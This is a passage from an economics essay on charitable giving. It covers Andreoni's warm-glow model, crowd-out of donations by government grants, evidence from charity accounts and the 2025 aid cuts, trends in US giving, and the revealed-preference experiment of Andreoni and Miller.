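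The donor's crowd-out is 1 − *q*₂, which is less than complete whenever *q*₂ is positive. *q*₂ is positive if people want more glow as they get richer, as they do with most things they enjoy, but this is an extra assumption about tastes. Ribar and Wilhelm point out that without such assumptions people might respond to a grant by giving more, or by cutting their gifts by more than a dollar for each dollar granted. Giving more would make sense for someone who enjoys joining a cause that is already doing well.

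Even when crowd-out is incomplete, it can be nearly complete, depending on who else gives. The equation for Δ*G* implies that if the government taxes one giver a dollar and grants it to the charity, the total rises by *K*(1 − θ), where θ is the taxed person's index. Taxing a pure altruist adds nothing. Taxing someone with a low index adds nearly *K* dollars, but *K* may be tiny. Suppose the government taxes Bill, a warm-glow giver, $10 and grants it to the charity. Bill cuts his gift by only 20 cents, but Ann, a pure altruist, cuts hers from $20 to $10.40, so the charity gains only 20 cents. One pure altruist can offset almost all of a grant funded by taxing a warm-glow giver, as long as she is still giving something. Andreoni's result for a single donor therefore doesn't carry over directly to a charity with several.

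Vesterlund and her co-authors raise a different objection. Andreoni built the model to fit field studies that had already found crowd-out well short of complete, so finding incomplete crowd-out again does not test the model. They therefore looked for an implication of the model that he had not intended, and found one in the pattern of the earlier table. Under fairly general conditions, crowd-out should shrink as other people give more, and an experimenter can check this by controlling the others' gifts.

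### Subsidies to giving

Governments also support charities by making gifts cheaper, usually through a tax deduction or a rebate. In the theory of pure altruism, even this can leave a charity's total funding unchanged. Suppose the government raises a fixed sum in taxes for a charity, uses part of it to refund donors 20 cents for each dollar they give, and grants the charity the rest. A donor who gives another dollar gets 20 cents back, but the grant falls by 20 cents, so the donor is 80 cents poorer and the charity 80 cents richer. Each dollar of consumption the donor gives up still adds a dollar to the charity's funds, as it did without the subsidy, so a pure altruist who understands this will choose the same consumption and the same total for the charity.

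In Andreoni's model, subsidies raise giving because they are a real price cut for warm-glow givers, who now pay 80 cents for the warm glow of giving a whole dollar.

Andreoni also concluded that subsidies Pareto-dominate direct grants, meaning that replacing a grant with a suitable subsidy can make some people better off and nobody worse off. Consider a hundred donors with $50,000 each, all pure warm-glow givers who spend about 0.8% of their after-tax income on gifts. The government can raise $100 from each of them and spend it either on a direct grant or on subsidizing their gifts.

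| | Grant to the charity | 20% rebate on gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Tax per donor | $100 | $100 |
| Donor pays out of pocket | $400 | $400 |
| Gift in the donor's name | $400 | $500 |
| Charity receives in total | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Left for the donor to live on | $49,500 | $49,500 |

The charity has the same amount of money under both policies, and so does each donor. But with the rebate, each donor has given $500 instead of $400 and enjoys more warm glow, so every donor is better off.

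This advantage depends on what produces the glow. If donors take satisfaction in the amount on the receipt, the rebate does better. If they take satisfaction in what they gave up, the two policies tie, because donors give up $400 under each. U(*c*, *G*, *g*) has to treat *g* as either the receipt amount or the sacrifice, and that choice determines whether the model favors the rebate.

The two policies also rank equally if a government decides to leave warm glow out of social welfare. *Optimal tax treatment of private contributions for public goods* (Diamond, 2006) derives the best tax policy both with and without warm glow in social welfare, and finds that the conclusions are sensitive to this choice. One argument for leaving it out is that the government would otherwise arrange its finances to produce pleasant feelings, when the purpose of the charity is to feed people.

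Diamond also found a reason to subsidise gifts that doesn't involve warm glow. Suppose the best-paid workers pay for a public good through subsidised donations. If one of them moves to an easier, worse-paid job, their donation stops and the public good shrinks. This makes the move less attractive, so the government can tax top earners a little more heavily without driving them into easier jobs. The argument assumes that collecting donations costs nothing. Since fundraising is expensive, Diamond offered the result as a study of the mechanism, not as advice to governments.

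### Putting numbers on the index

In his 1990 article, Andreoni also tried to identify the more altruistic givers. He calibrated the model with Cobb-Douglas preferences, the same family as the logarithmic example, and chose parameters to match econometric studies of giving. The resulting altruism coefficients fall as income rises, except in the highest income class, so below that class, moving income from richer givers to poorer ones should increase total giving. Andreoni found that accounting for warm glow sometimes reversed the predicted effect of a policy, and concluded that the conventional view of charitable giving might be inaccurate.

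The calibration shows what might happen more than what does. It assumes a particular form for preferences and inherits any errors in the studies that it uses. There is also a simpler reading of the pattern. Since *q*₁ + *q*₂ is 1 minus the crowd-out from a gift that costs the donor nothing, the index is

θ = *q*₁ / (1 − crowd-out).

Suppose a household gives away 2 cents of each extra dollar of income. The early crowd-out estimates of 5 to 28 cents on the dollar then put the index between 0.021 and 0.028. With crowd-out that low, the index mostly measures how much of an extra dollar a household gives away. Because giving typically rose less than proportionally with income, richer households would give away less of each extra dollar and score lower on the index, regardless of how they felt about the people they were helping. The exception at the top would follow if the very rich give away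 more of each extra dollar than the households just below them.

### Bequests and public debt

The 1989 article applied the same reasoning to families. In 1974 Robert Barro had argued that it makes no difference whether a government pays for its spending with taxes or with debt. If the government cuts taxes by $1,000 today and borrows the money, the next generation will pay higher taxes to service the debt. Parents who care about their children's welfare will foresee this and leave them correspondingly more. In the words of Abel and Bernheim, the family behaves like a "single, infinite-lived individual", and borrowing gives such an individual nothing new to spend. Andrew Abel notes that the argument requires parents to be leaving bequests already. Parents who leave nothing, and would take money from their children if they could, will spend the tax cut.

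Andreoni's point applies even to parents who do leave bequests. Here the bequest is the gift, and the child's total resources are the public good. Government debt takes money from the child and gives it to the parent, the reverse of a tax-funded grant. If parents enjoy leaving a bequest for its own sake, they won't treat the child's future tax bill as exactly equivalent to a smaller bequest, so they will pass on only part of the tax cut to the child. For example, parents who receive a $1,000 tax cut might add $600 to the bequest and spend $400 now. Debt then raises current spending, as Keynesian economists had always said, even though the parents are neither short-sighted nor selfish.

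### Sympathy and glow in one formula

Edgeworth's coefficient and Andreoni's glow both turn a selfish utility function into one that can explain a gift, and it is easy to run them together. Writing them in the same formula shows how they differ. Suppose that a donor maximises

P(*c*) + λΠ(*G*) + *v*(*g*),

where P is the donor's own welfare, Π is the recipients' welfare when the charity has *G* to spend, and *v* is the glow. Andreoni's U(*c*, *G*, *g*) doesn't have to be a sum, but this is its simplest form. With *v* set to zero, the donor is one of Edgeworth's sympathetic agents and also one of Andreoni's pure altruists. With λ set to zero, the donor is a pure warm-glow giver. The coefficient λ multiplies somebody else's welfare, whoever brings it about, while *v* depends on the donor's own act.

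To put the difference in dollars, suppose each dollar the recipient has is worth 20 cents to the donor (λ = 0.2), and a gift of *g* dollars brings a glow worth 16√(*g*/10) dollars. A donor with both motives will give $10, because the tenth dollar brings 80 cents of glow and 20 cents of sympathetic satisfaction. The recipient can get $10 in three ways, and the table shows what each is worth to the donor, compared with the recipient getting nothing.

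| Donor's motives | Donor gives $10 | Government taxes the donor $10 and passes it on | A stranger gives $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy only | −$8 | −$8 | +$2 |
| Warm glow only | +$6 | −$10 | $0 |
| Both | +$8 | −$8 | +$2 |

Sympathy adds $2 in every column. A larger λ would raise this amount equally in all three, so no degree of sympathy can change how a donor ranks them. A donor moved only by sympathy is indifferent between giving and paying the tax, and would always rather that the stranger paid. Warm glow adds $16 to the left-hand column only. A donor with both motives prefers giving $10 to seeing a stranger give it, although the recipient gets the same $10 and the donor ends up $10 poorer.

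Even this donor free rides a little. If a stranger offered to pay the last of the ten dollars, the donor would accept, saving $1 and losing about 82 cents of glow. The same is true of anyone who satisfies the condition U*c* = U*G* + U*g*. Letting somebody else give the last dollar saves the donor U*c* and loses U*g*. The difference is U*G*, which is positive for anyone who cares about the charity at all. Impure altruists therefore want to give, but they would still like others to give more.

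The two terms also differ in whether they depend on the money reaching the recipient. If a thief takes the $10 first, Π doesn't rise and a sympathetic donor has paid for nothing. In the formula, the glow stays the same, because *v* depends only on what the donor gave. Most donors would mind the theft a good deal, which suggests that their satisfaction in giving rests partly on believing that the gift does some good. Andreoni and Payne accept this, and write that the utility of the glow is not separate from the donor's concern for the recipient. The two motives are then less independent than the separate arguments *G* and *g* in U(*c*, *G*, *g*) suggest.

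## Warm glow when the givers are many

If the satisfaction of giving depends partly on the good that a gift does, it may weaken as other people give more. The purely altruistic motive to give weakens in this way, which is why average giving falls towards zero as the population grows in Andreoni's 1988 theorem. Only some forms of warm glow prevent this decline.

### A floor under the average gift

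Take again the impure altruist whose utility is

(1 − *a* − *b*) ln *c* + *a* ln *G* + *b* ln *g*,

and suppose that *n* identical people with wealth *w* all have these preferences. Each of them gives until a dollar spent at home is worth exactly as much as a dollar given away:

(1 − *a* − *b*)/(*w* − *g*) = *a*/*G* + *b*/*g*.

Everyone gives the same amount, so *G* is *ng* and the right-hand side becomes (*a*/*n* + *b*)/*g*. Solving for the share of wealth that each person gives leads to

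*g*/*w* = (*a*/*n* + *b*)/(1 − *a* + *a*/*n*).

The population size *n* appears only in the term *a*/*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows. Because *b* does not change, the share falls toward *b*/(1 − *a*), or toward zero if *b* is zero.

Everyone in the table has $50,000. In the middle columns, *a* is 0.09 and *b* is 0.01. In the last column, *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.

| Donors | Each gives, with warm glow | Share of wealth | Altruism's part in the reason for the last dollar | Each gives, without warm glow |
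|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | 10% | 90% | $5,000 |
| 10 | $1,034 | 2.1% | 47% | $549 |
| 100 | $598 | 1.2% | 8% | $55 |
| 1,000,000 | $549 | 1.1% | under 0.001% | half a cent |

Although warm glow has a ninth of the weight of altruism in these preferences, it accounts for nearly all the giving once there are a hundred donors. This is because another dollar now does the charity much less good, even though donors are as altruistic as before (*a* is still 0.09).

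This makes it hard to infer motives from the size of gifts. Someone with an *a* of 0 and a *b* of 0.011 would also give about $549 in a population of a million. In a large population, someone who cares a great deal about the charity's work can give the same amount, year after year, as someone who doesn't care about it at all.

### Crowd-out as the population grows

Economists have usually hoped to separate the two people by watching how they react to a government grant. Ribar and Wilhelm worked out what impure altruism implies for that test when donors are many. Let *r* be the amount by which one donor cuts their gift when other people, or the government, give a dollar more. If *n* identical donors react in this way to a grant and to one another, the share of the grant that they cancel is

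*S*/(1 + *S*), where *S* = *nr*/(1 − *r*).

As the population grows, *n* rises, which pushes crowd-out up. But the charity also gets richer, so each donor may care less about one more dollar, and *r* may fall. Whether crowd-out rises overall depends on how fast *r* falls.

| Donors | *r* stays at 10 cents | *r* is 10 cents divided by *n* | *r* is 10 cents divided by *n*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
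| 10 | 53% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 92% | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 9.1% | 0.01% |

In the left-hand column, one donor cancels a tenth of the grant. The next donor treats the remaining 90 cents as money from somebody else and cancels part of that, and so on until almost nothing is left, even though each donor is moved mostly by warm glow. In the right-hand column, each donor's reaction shrinks faster than the number of donors grows, so the grant remains intact.

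Partial crowd-out survives only in the middle column, where *r* shrinks exactly as fast as *n* grows. Ribar and Wilhelm call this a knife-edge case, since a slightly faster or slower decline in *r* makes crowd-out zero or complete. Their result undercuts the common reading that crowd-out of 28 cents on the dollar means donors are roughly 28% altruistic. With enough donors, crowd-out should in theory be close to 0 or 100 cents on the dollar, so any other estimate needs a different explanation, such as too few donors or bias.

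The logarithmic preferences belong to the right-hand column. To show how quickly crowd-out falls as donors are added, Ribar and Wilhelm set *a* at 0.09 and *b* at 0.01 and calculated that donors would cancel 70% of a tax-funded grant with one donor, 37% with ten, 15% with fifty and 9% with a hundred. They warned that the figures depend on incomes, existing government spending and the choice of logarithms. If the government initially spends nothing, the same preferences imply 91%, 48%, 16% and 9%, so initial spending matters when there are few donors but hardly at all when there are a hundred. Crowd-out never reaches zero here because the tax leaves donors poorer, and they give away about 1.1% of each dollar they have.

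A laboratory group has a few members, while a charity may have thousands of donors, so the same people could show substantial crowd-out in an experiment and almost none in a charity's accounts. Ribar and Wilhelm proposed this explanation to reconcile the two bodies of evidence, which economists had treated as contradictory.

### Warm glow that fades

Ribar and Wilhelm found a sufficient condition for crowd-out to go to zero, rather than become complete, as the number of donors grows. They call it a "strictly operative" motive. The glow from the first dollar a person gives must be worth more to them than spending that dollar on themselves, by some margin that doesn't shrink however much the charity receives. Such a person would give something even if the charity had no use for the money. When everyone meets this condition, total giving grows in proportion to the population, another dollar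 to the charity comes to matter very little to anyone, and a grant no longer affects what people give. The proof also assumes that donors are identical and that their appetites for consumption and for glow don't flatten out as the charity grows.

Warm glow can fail this test. Their counterexample is a donor with utility

(1 − θ) ln *c* + θ ln(*G* + *g*).

The donor's own gift counts once in the total and once more on its own account, so a dollar of their own is worth two dollars of anybody else's. That is warm glow by any reasonable definition. But if *n* identical people have these preferences, each gives

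*g* = 2θ*w* / [(1 − θ)(*n* + 1) + 2θ],

which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With θ at 0.1 and wealth of $50,000, a lone donor gives $5,000, ten donors give $990 each, a hundred give $110 and a million give about a cent. The total levels off at about $11,100. That is twice what pure altruists with the same θ would provide, so the glow has raised the total without keeping up the average gift. Each donor takes back 45 cents for every extra dollar from elsewhere, whether the charity has a thousand dollars or a billion, and crowd-out becomes complete.

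These preferences are plausible for someone who feels that their $20 matters at a struggling shelter but hardly at all at a charity with billions. If people get their warm glow from a sense of having made a difference, and they measure that difference against the charity's budget, the glow fades as the budget grows. It lasts if they think of the gift as a meal for a particular person, because the meal is the same size however rich the charity is.

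Real populations contain people of both sorts. In *Andreoni-McGuire Algorithm and the Limits of Warm-Glow Giving*, Yildirim (2014) handled this mixture by extending Andreoni and McGuire's ranking of donors by the total at which each one stops giving. Suppose that three people each value another dollar for the charity at 400/*G* dollars, where *G* is the total it has received. Eve gets no glow, so she stops once the total reaches $400. Dev gets 90 cents of glow from his first dollar, so he needs only 10 cents of value from altruism and stops at $4,000. Carla gets $1.20 of glow from her first dollar, so she gives something however large the total is.

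If everybody resembles Dev or Eve, crowd-out is complete in a large economy. If more than a negligible fraction of people resemble Carla, it is zero, because their gifts raise the total past the point where everyone else stops giving. According to the working-paper version, only people who act like pure warm-glow givers then still contribute, so crowd-out reflects their behavior. Dev does not give, although he cares about the charity as much as Carla does and also enjoys giving. An economist who studied only donors would therefore conclude that altruism hardly existed.

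### Charity accounts

Theory allows large populations to behave in either way, but researchers can use charities' accounts to test which is right. The earliest estimates came from tax returns and household surveys, which record how much a family gave but don't match the gift to public spending on the same purpose. This biases the estimated crowd-out towards zero. In 1989 Bruce Kingma avoided this problem by comparing private gifts with public funding for individual National Public Radio stations. Ribar and Wilhelm report that Kingma and later researchers who used his method still found little crowd-out.

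Public radio has a drawback as a test of altruism, since the people who give to a station usually listen to it. Ribar and Wilhelm studied overseas relief instead, because American donors get no service in return. They followed 125 relief and development organisations from 1986 to 1992. On average, each received about $13 million a year from private donors and nearly $10 million from governments. Total American government aid changed little, but the government sent more of it through charities and shifted it between regions and purposes, so grants to individual charities varied considerably.

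The analysis compares each charity with itself over time, controlling for anything that affected all charities with the same activity or region in a given year, such as a famine, and for 147 changes of chief executive. With all these controls, an extra dollar of government money was associated with 13 cents less private giving, and the margin of error excluded a drop of more than 23 cents. The simplest comparison gave a drop of 2 cents. When Ribar and Wilhelm used the previous year's grants, which donors are more likely to have heard about, giving rose slightly with the grant, but the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An extra dollar spent by other charities doing similar work reduced giving by about 5 cents.

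If crowd-out must be either zero or complete, these numbers fit zero better. Ribar and Wilhelm concluded that warm glow alone motivates the last dollar of a gift to these charities, although donors may still care about the recipients.

Their controls leave two gaps. First, a charity may have a good year in which it writes better grant applications and better appeals, which raises both kinds of income and hides crowd-out. The standard remedy is an instrument, something that shifts grants but affects donations only through the grants, and they found none that convinced them. Second, donors may be altruists who don't know how much the government gives. To judge how much ignorance this would take, Ribar and Wilhelm imagined a pure altruist with an income of $50,000, of which $40,000 goes on necessities. This person gives $1,000 and would cut the gift by $100 if a tax paid for a $100 grant. For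 the gift not to change at all, the donor's uncertainty about the grant would need a standard deviation of $369. Such a donor would pay up to $71 to learn the true figure, and asking the charity costs almost nothing.

I find this calculation only partly reassuring, because it assumes that donors consider what they don't know, and many may never think about grants at all.

### When charities stop asking

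In 1998, Abigail Payne used an instrumental variable to address the problem of good and bad years. She predicted each charity's grants from total government transfers to individuals in its state, and her estimate of crowd-out rose from about zero to about 50%. Ribar and Wilhelm objected that transfers to individuals may reduce need directly. People would then give less because fewer of their neighbours were poor, and the estimate of crowd-out would include that drop in giving.

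A different question came from Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, which used the tax filings of 8,062 American charities between 1985 and 2002. When a charity gets a grant and its donations fall, have the donors backed away, or has the charity stopped asking? Their preferred estimates trace what happens after a $1,000 grant:

| Effect of a $1,000 grant | Change |
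|---|---|
| Spending on fundraising | −$137 |
| Donations lost because of less fundraising | −$772 |
| Donors' direct response to the grant | +$45 |
| Total change in donations | −$727 |
| Charity's net gain, including the fundraising it saves | +$410 |

Crowd-out here is about 73%, but the donors who were still being asked gave slightly more. In other versions of the analysis, donors' own response accounted for up to 30% of the crowd-out, or around 20 cents on the dollar. That is close to what Ribar and Wilhelm found when they held fundraising constant and so measured only the donors' response.

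The split depends on the method. Andreoni and Payne predicted a charity's fundraising partly from its debts and the cost of its premises, which works only if these don't influence donors other than through fundraising. They also left out more than 27,000 organisations that never reported at least one of grants, private donations and fundraising. The 73% therefore describes charities that have all three, and not small charities that have no fundraising to cut.

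Canadian charities' accounts separate individuals' gifts from other income, but American filings do not. In Andreoni and Payne's *Crowding Out Charitable Contributions in Canada*, which covers more than 6,000 charities for up to 15 years, grants left individuals' gifts largely unchanged but reduced income from other sources, including gifts from other charities. Any study that adds individuals' gifts to this other income will overstate how much ordinary donors react to grants.

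A charity's managers may have good reasons to stop asking, since they can't keep the surplus from an appeal, and donors and watchdogs tend to disapprove of charities that spend heavily on fundraising. But the finding is awkward for every model in which a donor weighs *c*, *G* and *g* in private, because if a donation disappears when the letters stop, the warm glow seems to depend on a prompt.

### Lotteries and other accidents of funding

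Another way to deal with good and bad years is to compare charities that won a grant with charities that applied and were turned down. Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2013) did this for applicants to Britain's National Lottery in *Do Grants to Charities Crowd Out Other Income?* According to the survey *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?*, published by IZA World of Labor, about 5,000 charities applied between 2002 and 2005. The winners weren't chosen at random, but their incomes had not been growing faster than the losers' beforehand. The grants didn't displace other income, and medium-sized charities gained some. This is good evidence of how a grant affects a charity that applies for one, but it can't separate the donors' reaction from the charity's, since a winner might advertise its success or work harder on its appeals.

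American state lotteries provide clearer evidence of how donors respond to public funding. Some states spend lottery revenue on education, and a study covering 1989 to 2009 used household surveys to compare donations to education in states with and without such lotteries. Donations were about 8% lower where a lottery paid for education, and heavier advertising of the lottery's support for education explained part of the difference. People seem to give a little less when they are told about the public money, which fits the suspicion that some of the near-zero estimates reflect donors' ignorance of public funding.

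IZA's survey also covers the American tax reform of 1986, after which a 1% rise in the cost of giving lowered donation revenue by about 4%. Charities that looked well funded from other sources lost more. A pure warm-glow giver would have no reason to cut donations to those charities more than to others, so at least some donors must consider whether a charity needs their money.

Comparisons between countries are much less informative. Higher social spending was associated with less volunteering in 24 rich countries between 1981 and 2000, while higher public spending was associated with more donations in a study of 19 countries. Culture, religion and wealth affect both government spending and private giving, and economists cannot hold them all constant.

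Estimates of crowd-out vary, as one would expect from so many designs. De Wit and Bekkers (2017) concluded in their meta-analysis, *Government support and charitable donations*, that the findings are less consistent than researchers had supposed and that crowd-out depends on context. In a later review, *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking described four theories, based on donors' preferences, political institutions, the signals that grants send about a charity, and the behaviour of the charities themselves. None of the four explained the evidence well enough. The signalling theory predicts that a grant can increase donations by indicating a charity's quality, whereas altruism predicts that donors will give less. A study might therefore find zero crowd-out because gifts from newly reassured donors roughly offset the cuts made by altruists.

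### The cuts of 2025

Most of this research concerns modest increases in public money. Ribar and Wilhelm warned against extending their results to large changes, since another dollar might matter again at a charity that lost most of its income. How much altruism would then return depends on the numbers. Suppose a million donors with the logarithmic preferences in the first table give $549 million between them, and the government withdraws a $1 billion grant. Concern for the charity makes them replace about $3,000 of it. If the government also returns the $1 billion to them as a tax cut, they give about $11 million more because they are richer, which is still a small fraction of the lost grant.

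The United States provided something like a test in 2025, when the government shut its foreign aid agency, USAID, and cancelled most of the agency's programmes. Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that donations for international affairs grew by 1.4% after inflation, to $33 billion. That increase was less than half a billion dollars, while the cuts were many billions. These are early figures from a single year in which the stock market also rose, so they can't establish how donors responded to the cuts, but they do rule out anything like dollar-for-dollar replacement in the first year.

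Some Americans said they had changed their giving because of the federal cuts or the government shutdown in a December 2025 survey, AP-NORC's *Most adults have donated to charities this year* (2025). Democrats and independents were more likely than Republicans to say so. An altruist's response to a cut shouldn't depend on party, unless the parties disagree about whether the money was doing any good. Desjacques (2026), summarizing research by de Wit and colleagues for people who run charities, concluded that private donations are unlikely to replace lost public funding and advised charities to present their work as a complement to the government's.

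### Matches and rebates

Crowd-out becomes less useful for identifying motives as the number of donors grows, because donors who care about the total and donors who don't will both ignore a grant. Changing the price of a gift avoids this problem. In *Impure Impact Giving*, Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2021) compared two ways to change the price, a rebate and a match, which adds to the gift.

Suppose two donors each give $100 when there is no subsidy, and would each buy 50% more of what they value if its price halved. One values the impact of their gift, counting every dollar the charity gets because of them. The other enjoys the size of the cheque they write.

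| | Impact donor writes a cheque for | Charity gets | Cheque donor writes a cheque for | Charity gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Half refunded | $150 | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| Matched one for one | $75 | $150 | $100 | $200 |

The impact donor and the cheque donor respond to a rebate in the same way. Under a match, the impact donor lets the matching money supply half the donation and spends less, while the cheque donor gives the same amount as before. Real donors may be a mixture of the two, so Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm model a person's own money and the match it brings in separately. The response to a match then depends on both the donor's ordinary reaction to price and the strength of the warm glow, so identifying the donor's preferences requires the responses to both the rebate and the match. Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm's 2021 article was the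 first to estimate both responses in a high-stakes setting.

Both donors in the table care about their own gift, so comparing matches with rebates shows which feature of the gift they value. Crowd-out can't identify this. The comparison also works in a population of any size, because it doesn't rely on donors noticing what other people give. However, it provides little evidence of how these donors would feel if the charity met its target without them.

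### Does giving persist?

Counted in dollars, American giving has held up roughly as the logarithmic warm-glow model predicts. Counted in givers, it has fallen a good deal.

Total giving reached $617.2 billion in 2025, according to Giving USA, up 3% from 2024 after inflation and the second-highest total on record in real terms. Individuals gave $394.2 billion, up 1.4%, and their 64% share was the second-lowest ever (Fortune, 2026). The rest came from foundations, bequests and companies. Individual giving fell from a high of 2.4% of disposable income in 2005 to 1.7% in 2022, its lowest since 1995, according to Axios' *Americans are giving to charity at lowest level in nearly 3 decades* (2023). It was still 1.7% in 2025. In the logarithmic model, people who give 1.7% must have a *b* of about 0.017 if *a* is small, so a weak warm-glow motive is enough to explain this level of giving.

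The share of households that give to charity has fallen. In a study that has followed more than 9,000 households since 2000, two-thirds gave in 2000, 50.9% in 2018 and 46.9% in 2020 (Indiana University Indianapolis, 2024). Among households that gave, the average gift rose from $2,792 in 2018 to $3,116 in 2020. Multiplying the share by the average gives about $1,420 per household across all households in 2018 and $1,460 in 2020, so the remaining donors made up for those who left.

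More recent figures from charities' own records show a similar pattern. The Fundraising Effectiveness Project reported in October 2026 that donations in the first half of the year rose 6.6% from a year earlier, while the number of donors fell 1.6%. People who gave $100 or less made up just over half of all donors, and their number fell by 4.2%.

Other surveys find more generosity, largely because they measure something different. CAF America's *7 key takeaways about generosity in the U.S.* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of American adults gave money, time or goods, such as clothes left at a thrift shop, in 2025, much the same as in 2024. The most serious counter-evidence is *Charity*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, which uses the Survey of Consumer Finances and finds that about 47% of households gave $500 or more in both 1991 and 2021. But prices roughly doubled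 in those thirty years, so $500 was a much smaller gift in 2021. The steady share is therefore compatible with fewer people giving, and it also suggests that the losses were concentrated among those who gave little.

Giving has also become more concentrated. According to Econofact's *The Changing Landscape of Charitable Giving in the U.S.* (2026), the top 1% of donors gave 19% of all contributions in 1960 and 44% in 2012.

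None of the models predicted this combination. With a logarithmic glow, everybody gives. With a glow like Carla's, the share of people who give doesn't depend on how many others there are, so a fall from two-thirds to less than half must come from a change in the people or their circumstances, such as lower incomes, a weaker taste for giving or fewer requests. Yildirim's ranking suggests one way large gifts could drive out small ones. If the rich give more, the charity's total passes the point at which people like Dev stop giving, leaving fewer donors who give more on average. The timing fits, but the effect is probably too small to explain the fall, because Ribar and Wilhelm found that an extra dollar for similar charities displaced only about 5 cents.

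## Whether giving follows a consistent set of preferences

Edgeworth's formula and Andreoni's both assume that a giver has a utility function that stays the same when the price of giving changes. Otherwise, neither formula could predict how people would respond to a match or a tax deduction. Economists can test this assumption without knowing the function's form. The method, called revealed preference, infers what people prefer from what they choose and checks whether any single utility function could have produced all of a person's choices.

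### Two budgets that cross

Suppose someone twice divides 60 tokens between themselves and a stranger. The first time, each token is worth 1 point if kept and 2 points to the stranger if passed. The second time, each token is worth 2 points if kept and 1 if passed. They therefore give up half a point for each point the stranger receives the first time, and two points the second time.

Suppose this person passes 5 tokens the first time, which leaves 55 points for themselves and 10 for the stranger. The second time they pass 50 tokens, for a division of 20 and 50. Under the first budget they could have passed 25 tokens for a division of 35 and 50, which gives them more than 20 and 50 does and gives the stranger the same. They chose 55 and 10 instead, so they must prefer it to 20 and 50. Under the second budget they could have passed 10 tokens for a division of 100 and 10, which gives them more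 than 55 and 10 does and gives the stranger the same. They chose 20 and 50 instead, so they must also prefer that to 55 and 10. No utility function that rises with both people's payoffs fits both choices.

Option A is directly revealed preferred to option B if a person chose A when B was affordable. These choices can form a chain, with A chosen over B, B over C, and so on. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if a chain leads from A to Z, the person never chooses Z when A would have cost less than their full budget. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of choices on straight budget lines satisfies GARP if and only if some increasing, continuous and concave utility function could have produced it.

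Consistency doesn't require the chooser to be generous, or even to give more when each point given up brings the stranger more points. The table lists the chooser's points first, then the stranger's.

| Chooser | Giving a point costs ½ | Giving a point costs 2 | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 60 and 0 | 120 and 0 | Yes |
| Equalising | 40 and 40 | 40 and 40 | Yes |
| Total-maximising | 0 and 120 | 120 and 0 | Yes |
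| The person above | 55 and 10 | 20 and 50 | No |

The equaliser passes 20 tokens when giving is cheap and 40 when it is expensive, but chooses the same division both times. Each person ends up with 40, where the two budget lines cross.

Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how severe a violation is. It is the largest fraction by which one can multiply a person's budgets and remove the contradiction. In the example, the division of 20 and 50 would have used 45 of the 60 points available under the first budget, so the index is 0.75. A perfectly consistent person scores 1.

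### Andreoni and Miller's experiment

*Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) applied this test to 176 students from economics courses. Each student divided tokens with an anonymous partner under eight budgets, or eleven in the last of the five sessions. The budgets ranged from 40 to 100 tokens, and giving the partner a point cost the student between a quarter of a point and four points. A point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one randomly chosen decision.

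Eighteen students violated GARP. For 14 of them, an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the violation. The other four scored 0.98, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.83, so all 18 were more consistent than the person in the example.

A low violation rate is weak evidence of consistent preferences if the budgets give people few chances to contradict themselves. To check this, Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random, and 78% of them violated the axioms on eight budgets and 95% on eleven. A better reason for caution is that 40 students always kept everything, which cannot violate the axioms. Even among the other students, only 13% violated them.

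Students also gave less when giving cost more. In the three budgets with 60 tokens, they passed an average of 19.4 tokens when giving a point cost half a point, 14.6 when it cost one, and 12.7 when it cost two. Eckel (2021) reviews the experiment's influence in *Giving according to GARP* and concludes that people respond to the price of giving, and to how much they have, in much the same way as when they buy goods.

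### Three kinds of giver

These averages hide large differences between people. Of the 176 students, 43% behaved exactly like one of the three consistent choosers in the table. Andreoni and Miller assigned each of the others to the closest of the three.

| Type | Exact fit | Closest fit | Share of all students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 40 | 43 | 47% |
| Equalising | 25 | 28.5 | 30% |
| Total-maximising | 11 | 28.5 | 22% |

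(One student was equally close to two types.)

For the students who fitted a type only roughly, Andreoni and Miller estimated the utility function

U = [*a*·*s*^ρ + (1 − *a*)·*o*^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where *s* is the student's own payoff and *o* the partner's. The number *a* measures selfishness, and ρ measures how readily the student trades one person's payoff for the other's. If ρ is 1, only the weighted sum matters. As ρ becomes very negative, the student cares only about whoever has less.

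Maximising this function is the same as maximising *s*^ρ/ρ + λ*o*^ρ/ρ, where λ = (1 − *a*)/*a*. This is Edgeworth's P + λΠ, with welfare depending on money in the same way for both people, so the estimates imply a coefficient of effective sympathy, λ, for each group. The last three columns give the share of tokens each group would pass according to its estimated function.

| Group | ρ | λ | Giving costs ½ | Giving costs 1 | Giving costs 2 |
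|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly selfish | 0.62 | 0.32 | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Mostly equalising | −0.35 | 0.53 | 34% | 38% | 43% |
| Mostly total-maximising | 0.67 | 0.74 | 62% | 28% | 9% |

The equalising and total-maximising groups both put substantial weight on the partner's payoff, and they differ more in ρ than in that weight. When giving becomes expensive, the equalising group passes more tokens to protect the partner's payoff, while the total-maximising group keeps its tokens because that produces a larger total.

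The exact total-maximisers come closest to Edgeworth's utilitarian, for whom λ is 1. Someone who maximises *s* + λ*o* passes everything when λ is above the price of giving and nothing when it is below. These eleven students passed everything at a price of a half and nothing at a price of two, so their λ could be anywhere between 0.5 and 2. At a price of one, six of them kept everything, which suggests a λ of no more than 1, and only one gave everything away.

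By the same arithmetic, the forty selfish students may not all have been perfectly selfish. In the first four sessions the lowest price of giving was a third, so anyone with a λ below a third who simply added up payoffs would have kept every token. A person with the λ of 0.067 that Anderson and colleagues estimated from public goods games would have looked purely selfish. Such a person gives only when a dollar brings others at least about $15, as it may in a very large group or at an effective charity. Andreoni and Miller acknowledged that students they called perfectly selfish might respond to a wider range of prices.

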